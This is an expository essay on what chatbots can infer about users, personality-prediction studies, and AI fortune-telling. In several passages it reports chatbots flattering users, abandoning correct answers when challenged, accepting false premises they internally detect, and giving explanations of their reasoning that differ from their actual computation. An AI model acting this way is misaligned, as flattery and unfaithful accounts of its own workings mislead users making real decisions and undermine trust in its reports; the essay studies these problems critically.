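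People say that they want more than warmth. When the technology workers ranked seven aspects of an empathic chatbot, they most often put grasping the user's perspective and goals first. One remarked that a wrong answer delivered with emotion doesn't help. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed said that empathy includes challenging their opinions when appropriate. This seems to conflict with the majority's choice of the sycophantic chatbot. People may value being challenged in principle but enjoy it less when the subject is their own plans. The setting also differs, because about 44% of the technology workers' conversations were requests for information or help with a task, where users can often see that an answer has missed the point.

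A single bad reply can spoil the impression of understanding. Conversations with at least one reply that the user considered poor scored about 0.66 points lower overall, after the researchers allowed for differences between users, topics and chatbots. Sometimes the chatbot had little chance of doing better because the user hadn't said what they wanted. One person who wanted to adopt leadership skills typed "simple steps to adopt" and got an answer about adopting a child. The same person marked the chatbot down for not offering videos, though they had never asked for any. A clarifying question might have prevented the first mistake, but a low rating for empathy can reflect a wish the user never expressed.

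When users correct a chatbot, the correction has to last. In the *PAIR* trial, six people saw the agent take their feedback into account, while nine said their corrections didn't persist or they had eventually stopped making them. If Dana gives up telling a chatbot that her problem is her manager and not the work, their conversations may go more smoothly even though its notes about her are still wrong.

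## What models can correctly infer about a person

A chatbot that makes people feel understood may also be right about them. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's conclusions with facts they withheld from it. Many of these tests use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Each person fills in a questionnaire, the model estimates their scores from other material, and the researchers compare the two. The result means little without a baseline, the accuracy someone could achieve by guessing without knowing anything about the person.

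### Twenty answers and nine other questionnaires

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) told language models how 816 people in China had answered 20 Big Five personality questions, such as whether they have frequent mood swings or are the life of the party. The models then had to play each person and fill in nine other questionnaires that the person had also completed, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and self-compassion.

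Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly traits went together among the simulated people, did the same for the 816 real people, and compared the two patterns. Their main result was an R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison doesn't pair each simulated person with the real one, so shuffling the real people's names wouldn't change the figure. It shows that the models capture links between traits, such as worriers' tendency to report more stress, but not that they describe each person accurately. The models also exaggerate these links, which were about 1.4 times as strong in Gemini 2.5 Flash's simulations as among the real people.

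Accuracy about individuals was lower. For the five models whose figures Liu and colleagues list, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.37 and 0.44. The models predicted nearly as well as algorithms trained on the dataset itself, so much of the remaining error is probably due to the limited information in 20 answers.

Models that reason in writing usually began by summarizing the answers in a short description, such as someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". An astrologer could have written the same description, but when the models had only such descriptions to work from, their predictions were nearly as good as those from the answers themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. A vague-sounding description can therefore carry real information if its writer knew something about the person, whereas the writer of Dana's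 reading had only a birth date and a remark about Mondays.

### What a correlation of 0.3 says about one person

A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they line up perfectly. Suppose a model's estimates of anxiety have a correlation of 0.3 with people's real scores, both follow a bell curve, and the model places Dana above 84% of people. The best guess is then that her real score is higher than about 62% of people's, but there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it is below the 26th percentile or above the 90th.

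If the model only classified each person as more or less anxious than the median, it would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An advertiser with a million customers could profit from that advantage, but Dana could learn very little about herself from it.

### Personality from interviews, chats and posts

People rarely give a chatbot questionnaire answers, so tests that use ordinary language are closer to how a chatbot usually infers things about a person. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between a model's estimates of a Big Five trait and people's own questionnaire scores was 0.25. For the single item "is outgoing, sociable", all three models' estimates correlated slightly negatively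 with people's own answers. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, which makes its scores noisy and would lower any correlation. When a model repeated the task, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so its consistency was not a sign of accuracy.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports higher correlations from asking people about each trait. In 20 short chats, a model asked 33 people questions such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations between the resulting scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

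Participants then rated the accuracy of each set of scores, and the average rating was about 4 out of 5 for both. For agreeableness and extraversion, the two methods had given reliably different scores, but participants rated them about equally accurate. If people can accept two different estimates of their agreeableness, their approval of either one is weak evidence that it is correct.

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of "digital twins", models that each imitate one person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data. The outcomes included attitudes to hiring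 algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, which may be harder to predict from a personal profile than stress is from a question about mood swings.

The last column of this table shows, for each correlation, the share of people a model would correctly place above or below the median, again assuming bell curves.

| Test | What the model had | Correlation | Right about above or below the median |
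|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* | Over 500 answers | 0.20 on average | 56% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview | At most 0.25 for a trait | Up to 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 answers | 0.37 to 0.44 on average | 62–65% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62–70% |

An earlier project seems to have done much better. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* recounts that it built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and that the twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on a large social survey. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin would have to match only 68% to score 85%. Some of those matches would also come from questions that most people answer the same way.

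Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested how well a model can do without any personal information. They had four models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, with and without the user's posts. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.58 points without the posts and 0.50 with them. Two much smaller models had an error of 0.47 without the posts, lower than GPT-4's error with them.

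They could do this because these users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25. A model that rates everyone as open will look accurate in such a group. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The posts sometimes helped, for example by cutting GPT-4's error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60, but the benefit wasn't consistent across models and traits. All four models are old, and a current one might infer more from the same posts.

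All these tests treat people's descriptions of themselves as the truth, so a model's correct inference about something a person wouldn't admit would count as an error.

### What chat histories reveal

Age, sex and country are easier to check than personality. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), GPT-4 inferred attributes such as location and income from Reddit users' comments. Up to 85% of its first guesses matched labels from people who had studied the same profiles.

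Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used real ChatGPT histories and survey answers from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They filtered out messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then had the model Llama 3.3 read the rest. They scored the model with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing members of a group and including the wrong people.

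| | Llama 3.3 | Simpler program using features of the text | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model clearly inferred something about these people. When it eventually settled on the correct country or gender, the first 5% of the history was enough for the typical user. Some of this is easy to explain, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably the one from Brazil. The filter also looked only for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so messages that named a city or a currency may have remained.

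The errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It placed many Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had advanced technical skills. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A chatbot's guess about someone is therefore more likely to be right if she fits the stereotype of people who write such messages. For example, a 50-year-old who asks about 3D modelling software might get a reading meant for someone in her twenties.

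In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) examined conclusions more like those in a reading. Their tool went through 18 people's ChatGPT histories and listed inferences about their character, relationships, habits and goals, each linked to the messages behind it. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she saw the suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

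Participants rated 215 inferences and gave 77% of them at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but no one checked the inferences independently. Forer's students accepted a similar share, 78%, of the statements in a sketch he had given to all of them. The two figures come from different scales and kinds of statement, but their similarity shows why participants' approval isn't enough to establish accuracy. The tool did base its inferences on evidence, and some were wrong in ways that Forer's statements could hardly be. One participant had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It also treated another person's single request as a habit. Having participants also rate inferences from a stranger's history would show how much of the 77% depended on using the right person's messages.

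### Guesses written as facts

A model that can draw sound conclusions about a person may still add unsound ones when someone asks it to write. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a weekend of rock climbing and a cat that had knocked over some coffee. The models then did six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, describing the person's flat and saying what stresses the person most.

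Another model sorted all 143,616 resulting claims by whether the three facts supported them, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 95% of a sample. Each of the 12 models lacked adequate support for between 35% and 49% of its claims. The share of claims without adequate support was 27% for gifts, where a model could suggest something for a climber, and 58% for flats, about which it had no information. It was 40% for sources of stress, the task most like Dana's question.

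An unsupported claim can still be true, and some of the tasks more or less required invention, such as describing an unseen flat. But when the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, with the evidence for each point, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. Dana would probably get a shorter and more reliable answer if she asked for a list of what her message shows about her job, with the words that support each point, than if she asked for a reading.

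Models can also store their guesses in memory. In a small trial with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to retain what they had stored, which exaggerates the problem, but a user who saw such a guess months later could easily mistake it for something the chatbot had learned.

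### Accuracy and the feeling of being understood

*PAIR* lets us compare people's ratings of their own feelings with a system's estimates, because it collected both in the same conversations. The researchers recruited 24 American adults, and 19 completed the two-week study, with 1,093 sessions between them. In each session, a person described an event and rated their feelings on nine-point scales, while the system estimated those feelings from the description, an earlier interview and notes from previous sessions.

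The system did well at estimating how pleasant or unpleasant people felt. Its estimates were off by 1.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.68 with people's own ratings. A program that looked up the emotional tone of each word was off by 1.7 points and had a correlation of 0.32. The system's language model reached 0.64 without the researchers' instructions, so most of the advantage came from the model's ability to read a description in context. The system was much worse at estimating how calm or agitated people felt, with a correlation of 0.24. It worked from text alone, even when people spoke, so it couldn't use cues such as a shaking voice.

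The size of these errors had little to do with how well users felt the system understood them. For all three scales, the margin of error for the correlation included zero. That rules out a strong link, but a weak one is still possible, especially since the trial had so few participants, most of them young and used to AI. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a more accurate system would have received higher ratings.

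Users never saw the numbers, but they noticed some of the errors. Eight described cases where *PAIR* identified the kind of emotion but got its strength wrong, and one said her feelings were taken "way too extreme". People can catch a mistake about how they feel now because they can compare it with the feeling itself. Dana has nothing to compare with a claim about what will happen after her birthday.

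### Forecasts and readings

Researchers can also test a model's predictions about the future, if they are definite enough. The forecasting site Metaculus does this by asking AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions about public events.

Such questions have a deadline and an outcome that anyone can check, and forecasters can draw on news, statistics and the record of similar events. They answer with probabilities, so a scoring rule can penalise false confidence. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

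Dana could turn "a door opens" into the question "Will I have signed a contract with a new employer by 30 June?" Suppose that 20% of people in her position do. A model that always answers 20% would have an average squared error of 0.16, while a fortune-teller who promises every client a new job would have one of 0.80. To improve on 0.16, the model would need evidence of how Dana differs from the others, such as how many applications she had sent. Journalists don't report on her job search, so nearly all of that evidence would have to come from her.

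### Whether a text predictor can understand

None of these scores settles whether a model understands what it reads. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot understand language. They distinguished form, the words themselves, from meaning, the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Intentions usually concern things outside language, so a system trained only on words has nothing from which to learn that relation.

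Bender and Koller illustrated this with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one person's place in small talk. Then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and has no useful answer. Bender and Koller argued that its earlier replies had worked only because the human reader made sense of them, much as Weizenbaum had said about ELIZA.

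Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the practical prediction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model is trained on thousands of descriptions of bears and the octopus had only one couple's messages. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, and many models now learn from images or from running computer code as well.

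Predicting text well can require a model of whatever produced it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the network's next moves changed to match. The same reasoning applies to people, since someone's beliefs and aims affect what they write next. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found internal representations of a user's age, gender, education and social class in a chatbot. Changing these representations changed the chatbot's answers.

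Researchers have since traced individual steps in larger models. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain as repetition of a familiar phrase. Liu and colleagues also found that a program matching questions by similarity of wording reproduced the pattern of human traits (R² = 0.52) much less well than the language models did.

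But an internal representation doesn't always determine the answer. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pandey, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which found components that detect a false premise even when the model's reply accepts it. Lindsey and colleagues asked their model how it had added two numbers. It described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed that it had used a different method. If Dana asks a chatbot how it knew she had outgrown her job, its explanation may likewise have little to do with how it produced the sentence.

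Sceptics can also point to models that define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested models on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't. A person who explains a rhyme scheme that well can nearly always use one, so a test that works for people may overestimate a model's ability. Those models are now old, and their failures are clearer evidence of uneven ability than of a lack of understanding. Sun and colleagues found similar unevenness in models that were careful when listing inferences about someone but not when writing about them.

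Neither position makes a birth chart informative. If Bender and Koller are right, the model arranges astrologers' phrases without understanding them, and Dana supplies the meaning. If their critics are right, the model may understand Pisces, Mondays and resignation letters as well as a perceptive human astrologer does, but that astrologer would still have only a date and a few sentences to work from. This limits what any reasoner's reply can reveal, whether or not the reasoner understands. Understanding would help with what Dana wrote about her job, and the most useful response to "I dread Mondays" would be to ask her what happens on them.

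## What people do with AI fortune-telling

Some people who ask a chatbot for a reading want a prediction. Many others want reassurance or fun, and they may care less whether the reading is true.

### How many people do it

The most relevant surveys measured fortune-telling and chatbot use separately. Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* (2025) surveyed 9,593 adults in October 2024. At least once a year, 28% consulted astrology or a horoscope, 11% tarot cards and 6% a fortune teller. Among all adults, 20% did these things mostly for fun and 10% mostly for helpful insights.

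Only 1% of adults said they relied on such practices a lot for major decisions, and another 5% said a little. But Pew asked this question only of people who were looking for insights, so people who consult horoscopes just for fun could not report being influenced by them. More than half of those asked relied on the practices at least a little. The survey also found that 27% of adults believed in astrology, about the same as the 29% in 2017. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so belief did not visibly rise in its first two years.

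*Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at Pew, found that 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (October 2026) used that figure in a headline announcing that "1 in 10 Americans are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". The figure would include people who tell a chatbot about a bad day and might miss those who ask it to read their cards for fun. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but neither the article nor the survey shows how many of them ask for readings.

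### What people ask for

Most of the detailed research on AI fortune-telling comes from China. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li and colleagues studied Xiaohongshu, a social media platform similar to Instagram, also known as RedNote. They searched for posts that mentioned both DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, and *xuanxue*, a popular term for divination and other mystical practices. They found 232 posts and 23,340 comments, all from before mid-April 2025. They also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners.

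General readings of a person's fate were the most common topic, with 6,307 posts and comments. Romance had 3,411, and work, study and exams had 3,195. Another 1,470 were about video games, often from players who wanted to know the luckiest minute to pay for a random prize. People also asked about lost earphones, lottery numbers and a dead puppy. In most of these cases, the user was uncertain about something they had little control over.

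Several interviewees liked that they could ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a person. One said she would never ask a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow. Another pointed out that a human diviner has to be paid or owed a favour. Some had tried AI fortune-telling only because it was free and they kept seeing it in their feeds, while others used it before an exam or when they were having relationship trouble.

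Users put a lot of work into their prompts. A typical prompt tells the model it is a master of Bazi, a Chinese system that interprets the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth, and asks it to follow the traditional method strictly. In most topics, 10 to 25% of posts and comments asked for or shared prompts. When one user complained of vague lottery predictions, another said it was unrealistic to expect the exact winning numbers and suggested asking for combinations of numbers to bet on.

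A better prompt can make a reading more detailed or more faithful to Bazi, but it can't give the model information about the next lottery draw. Users can also blame a wrong prediction on the prompt's wording instead of doubting the practice. One user who tried many templates found that "each one calculates a different result". Anyone who tries five templates and keeps the reading that fits best will probably be impressed, even if all five were guesses.

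### How users check a reading

Many users test their readings. The simplest method is to ask again in a new conversation, and some users lost faith when the answers differed. One wrote, "Three tries, three different answers." They were right to be suspicious, although the randomness in how a model chooses words is enough to explain why repeated readings differ.

Others compare answers from different chatbots. One user was reassured when DeepSeek, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave roughly the same reading of the user's career and wealth. Another pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it. When the user pasted Gemini's objections back into DeepSeek, it agreed with them, and the user concluded that Gemini seemed to know slightly more. But chatbots often abandon even correct answers when a user objects, so DeepSeek might have agreed whichever reading was better.

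Checking the chart is a sounder test, because the chart has a right answer. Users often complained that DeepSeek got the Bazi chart wrong before interpreting it. One user was born on the boundary between two periods of the year in the traditional calendar. Gemini got that chart wrong and wouldn't correct it, while ChatGPT got it right.

People who found such errors usually blamed the chatbot and not Bazi, though even a correct chart doesn't make the reading true. Li and colleagues note that anthropologists have seen people in many societies do the same, blaming a failed reading on a fault in the procedure and keeping their faith in the method.

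Professional diviners made similar complaints about charts and added that AI lacks spiritual power. One said that even a perfected model could replace only some entry-level diviners. Diviners have an obvious interest in saying this. Under posts about DeepSeek, some self-described fortune-tellers called it useless and then offered their own paid services.

### The traffic tickets

Li and colleagues interviewed a 24-year-old lawyer who called DeepSeek's tarot readings "incredibly accurate". She based this on her boyfriend's experience. He lives abroad, drives a lot and doesn't know the local traffic rules well, so he sometimes pushes through a yellow light or stays too long in a parking space. Afterwards he draws tarot cards, types them into DeepSeek and asks whether he has committed a violation.

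Sometimes the answer was that he was fine, sometimes that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and sometimes that he was definitely getting one. His girlfriend said the readings almost always matched what happened.

The first two answers both predict that he won't get a ticket. Most drives don't lead to one, so that prediction is nearly always right. The story about lazy police adds a claim he can't check, and it makes an uneventful drive seem like a lucky escape that the cards detected.

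Suppose he asks after 200 drives, and 10 of them lead to a ticket. DeepSeek predicts a ticket 20 times, but its predictions are unrelated to what happens. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Reading | Ticket | No ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're fine" or "they're too lazy" | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| "You're definitely getting a ticket" | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The reading is right 172 times out of 200 (86%), even though it contains no information. If the couple put the 19 false alarms down to luck and forget them, the score rises to 172 out of 181 (95%). Yet nine of the ten tickets came after a reading that predicted none.

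The couple would have to compare the two rows to find out whether the cards predict tickets. In this example, 5% of drives led to a ticket after either kind of reading. If tickets were much more common after a warning, the readings would contain some information, but not necessarily from the cards, because he might have told DeepSeek that he had just driven through a red light.

The couple kept no such record, as far as the interview shows, and the girlfriend was describing readings someone else had received. A ticket can also take weeks to arrive by post, so they may have counted some readings as correct before they knew the outcome.

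### Which readings get posted

Correct predictions are overrepresented on social media, as they may have been in the couple's memory. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot where they will rank in a job interview, and 100 of them get the right answer by luck. If half of those 100 post about it, and one in twenty of the other 900 do, there will be 50 posts about correct predictions and 45 about wrong ones. Someone scrolling through them would think the chatbot was right more than half the time, when it was wrong 90% of the time.

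People post about both correct and failed predictions. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes one person whom DeepSeek told to expect second place in an interview and who came second, and another who was told to expect an exam score of 638 and got 566. People seem readiest to report a miss when the prediction included a number or a date. On 8 April, one Xiaohongshu user complained that the job offer DeepSeek had predicted by 7 April hadn't come. A prediction that "things will soon turn around" is harder to report as a miss because it sets no deadline.

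The platforms' recommendation systems also favour posts that get a strong reaction, and an eerily accurate reading gets a stronger reaction than a wrong one. New users who see such posts will expect accuracy before they type anything. The bias towards accurate readings may be even stronger in the sample that Lin and colleagues studied, because on Xiaohongshu they collected the top 200 results for each combination of search words. The posts in their final collection had an average of 620 likes.

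Some of the correct predictions are useful for ordinary reasons. A chatbot told one person that their missing ring was near water, and they found it in the kitchen sink. People often take off their rings to wash up, so the sink was a sensible place to look even without fortune-telling.

### How many believe it

Findings from the two large collections of posts seem to conflict on how much people believe AI fortune-telling. Li and colleagues found more than twice as much belief as disbelief, while Lin and colleagues found more doubt than trust.

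| | Li and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 232 posts and 23,340 comments | 1,045 posts |
| Belief or trust | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Scepticism | Not counted separately | 36.1% |
| Disbelief or distrust | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Neutral, unclear or no view | 39.5% | 29.0% |

Among people who expressed a view, 71% were believers in the first study and 40% in the second. Most posts in both studies came from Xiaohongshu, so the platform can't explain much of the gap.

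How the researchers counted probably explains more. Lin and colleagues counted each post once. The other collection has about 100 comments for every post, so one popular thread full of excited replies could noticeably raise the share of believers. The comments also include advertisements from human diviners, which would raise the share of disbelievers.

The two studies also used different categories. Lin and colleagues had a separate category for doubts such as "Why do I feel like it's saying nice things on purpose?" Li and colleagues placed everything on a five-point scale from strong disbelief to strong belief, and used another DeepSeek model to do most of the sorting. On a sample of 224 comments, the model's agreement with two human coders was moderate to substantial, but lower than the coders' agreement with each other. Short comments are hard to classify. For example, Xiaohongshu users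 often write that they are "catching luck" from someone else's good reading, which could be a sincere hope, a joke or just good manners.

Neither percentage shows what Chinese chatbot users in general believe, because people with no interest in divination rarely comment on it. But doubt is common even among people who post about it. Enjoyment is more common than trust. In the collection of 1,045 posts, 61% had a positive attitude to AI fortune-telling, more than twice the share that trusted it. Many people seem to treat it the way most Americans treat horoscopes, as something to enjoy rather than trust.

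### Seventeen people who noticed the flattery

Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users, aged 20 to 43, and had each of them ask a chatbot for a new reading during the interview. Seventeen noticed that the chatbot catered to them. Some replies included compliments, and others began with a difficulty but ended happily.

The interviewers asked directly whether the answer was "deliberately saying nice things", which may have led some people to agree. The number still shows that most users can recognise sycophancy in a reading when someone raises the possibility. Two users expected the flattery or readily accepted it because it gave them hope. Two others wanted a neutral tone, which they said would make the reading more credible.

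Seventeen of the 20 rated their confidence in an outcome, such as having a paper accepted, from 0 to 100% before and after the new reading. (The other three rated how likely they were to take some action, such as changing jobs.) Five people's confidence didn't change. The other twelve people's changed by an average of 13.5 points, based on the individual scores listed in the paper. The paper gives this average as 9.53 points, but that is the total change of 162 points divided by all 17 people.

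Of the twelve people whose confidence changed, eleven became more confident and one became less so, for an average net rise of 7.2 points across all 17. The largest change was a rise from 60 to 90 in a self-employed woman's confidence about her earnings. The one fall, from 80 to 60, was in a woman's confidence that she would reach her weight-loss goal. Two of the five people whose confidence didn't change had started at 100, so theirs couldn't rise.

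If rises and falls were equally likely, eleven or more rises out of twelve would happen only about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. But nobody gave two ratings without a reading in between. Talking about a goal for part of an hour might raise confidence by itself, and people might also give a higher second rating because they want to give the interviewer something to write down.

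Lin and colleagues suggest that readings can "calibrate" how certain people are. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often things turn out as expected, but the study didn't track how the papers, romances and salaries turned out. A 30-point rise in confidence after a flattering forecast could just as easily make calibration worse.

### Decisions that wait

The same interviews suggest that readings have more effect on when people act than on what they decide to do. One woman, much like Dana, was already strongly considering leaving her job. The chatbot advised her not to quit in 2025, which matched her own worries, and she stayed. Another participant postponed entering competitions, and a third suspended some investments. Someone who was leaning towards staying in her department felt surer after a reading that supported that choice. Most participants said they relied mainly on their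 own judgment, their finances and their families.

Timing and direction differ less than they seem to. A woman who puts off resigning for a year spends another year in a job she wanted to leave. For an investor, when to invest is a large part of the decision. These accounts also depend on people knowing what they would have done without the reading, which is hard to know. The woman who stayed had worries of her own and might have stayed anyway.

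Some of the smaller effects seem harmless or even good. One participant responded to a warning about her kidneys by resolving to go to bed earlier. The AI told another, who was miserable at work, that she longed for freedom and could treat the office as an "observation game". She reported that office politics drained her less afterwards. Both changes can be worth trying even if the readings behind them are false.

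### Making meaning with the cards

Several researchers argue that people should judge AI fortune-telling less by its accuracy than by what users do with it, because users turn to readings to think or to calm down. In the researchers' view, this doesn't require deceiving anyone.

Prock and colleagues give the most careful account, based on interviews with 12 tarot readers in North America who use AI. Someone thinking about a problem alone can easily repeat the same thoughts. A random card introduces something she didn't choose, and a chatbot can offer interpretations that wouldn't have occurred to her. One woman asks ChatGPT for three different interpretations and considers whether each could fit. Another reader calls it "a little bit of a yes man" and so asks it to point out blind spots. Many interpret the cards themselves before looking at the chatbot's version, partly to keep their skills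 from fading.

A tarot reading can help someone reflect even though a shuffled deck contains no information about their life. Suppose Dana draws a card that tarot books associate with rest, and the chatbot asks whether she is tired of her job or just tired. If she remembers dreading Mondays just as much after a two-week holiday, she has learned something about her job, with evidence that came only from her own memory.

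The account fits some of the 12 better than others. Three let the AI interpret the cards before they looked at the spread themselves. One of the experts made a claim about accuracy, saying that the AI often focuses on a different layer of a problem and that, in readings about the future, the AI's layer is "what actually ends up happening".

Prock and colleagues also point out that they studied people who read tarot, not people who go to someone else for a reading. Someone who knows the 78 cards and their traditional meanings is much better equipped to dispute a chatbot's interpretation than a newcomer with a copied prompt. The 12 participants were also unusual among tarot readers. When the researchers asked online forums for permission to advertise the study, most never replied, and most of those that did refused, often because the study involved AI. The researchers disclose that they have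 more than 40 years of combined experience practising tarot.

For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in China who had used AI for divination. They also observed online communities for three weeks in March 2025, collecting 1,842 posts and other interactions. They conclude that the value of an AI divination system depends on how well it meets users' psychological needs, not on how accurately it predicts.

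People commonly repeat a reading until they get one they like. A business owner told researchers that when he doesn't like a result, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it". The Xiaohongshu users who complained about inconsistent answers also asked more than once, but they did so to test the chatbot. Someone who stops only at a good reading will always end up with one, so the final reading is no evidence of his prospects.

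Other people can add to the reassurance. On Cece, a Chinese fortune-telling app, one user responded to a favourable astrological reading by declaring that they would pass an exam, and others replied that they would pass theirs too. Ling and colleagues describe this as a loop in which people strengthen one another's belief. The nervous students were also exchanging good wishes, which might comfort them even without the astrology.

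### Whether comfort needs belief

Li and colleagues argue that accuracy matters because divination can comfort people or settle their doubts only if they have at least some faith in what it tells them. A student who hears that she will pass has no reason to worry less unless she thinks the reading might be right. The habit of asking again also suggests some faith, since the business owner wouldn't mind a bad reading if he gave the readings no weight at all.

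One of their interviewees seems to be a counterexample. She was preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam and said she didn't really believe in the readings but that they made her less anxious. She may believe a little more than she admits, even to herself. Or something other than the prediction may have comforted her, such as putting her worry into words and getting a kind reply. Ling and colleagues interviewed someone who said he used AI divination to vent when he was frustrated, a kind of relief that doesn't require believing a forecast.

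Where comfort does depend on belief, it may also depend on a mistake about how the chatbot works. In the Fortune article, the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari write that oracles have often used random procedures, which make their answers seem disinterested, and that an answer has more authority when people can't see how it arose. A chatbot's workings are just as hard to see, but its answers aren't disinterested, because they respond to what the user seems to want.

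Some users haven't noticed that AI tends to give kind readings regardless. Two of the people Ling and colleagues interviewed praised AI for being more neutral than a human fortune-teller, who might try to please the client. Both had tried AI fortune-telling only once. A woman who used it at least once a week complained that it always told her to "stay hopeful" and that this no longer moved her. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but their accounts suggest that a reading may comfort people less once they know it would have been kind anyway.

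Ling and colleagues give belief a role in their recommendations, proposing that fortune-telling apps add a delay, such as ten seconds of blinking stars, to create a solemn mood and help users suspend disbelief. Theatre audiences suspend disbelief without being deceived, but a fortune-telling app, unlike a play, can advise people on decisions in their own lives, such as when to resign.

The meaning-making account therefore works best when a reading offers a question or an interpretation that the user can judge for herself. The question "Are you tired of the job or just tired?" can help Dana wherever it came from. But she can't judge the advice "Don't quit in 2025" by looking inward, and it is worth following only if there was a good reason for choosing that year.

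## When trust becomes overreliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the act of following advice. If Dana tells friends that her chatbot is wise but never follows its advice, she trusts it without relying on it. If she thinks little of it but follows its advice to wait before resigning, she relies on it without much trust. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong or has no evidence behind it, and underreliance means rejecting good advice.

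In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these mistakes. They warn that trust ratings don't show whether people follow a system at the right times, since someone may trust a system a lot just because it agrees with her.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions that each have two possible answers. The chatbot is right on 70 and wrong on 30, and she follows 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. She overrelies on the chatbot in 90% of the cases where it is wrong, which we would miss if we looked only at the 97% of right answers she accepts. She ends up with 71 correct answers, one more than if she had followed the chatbot every time.

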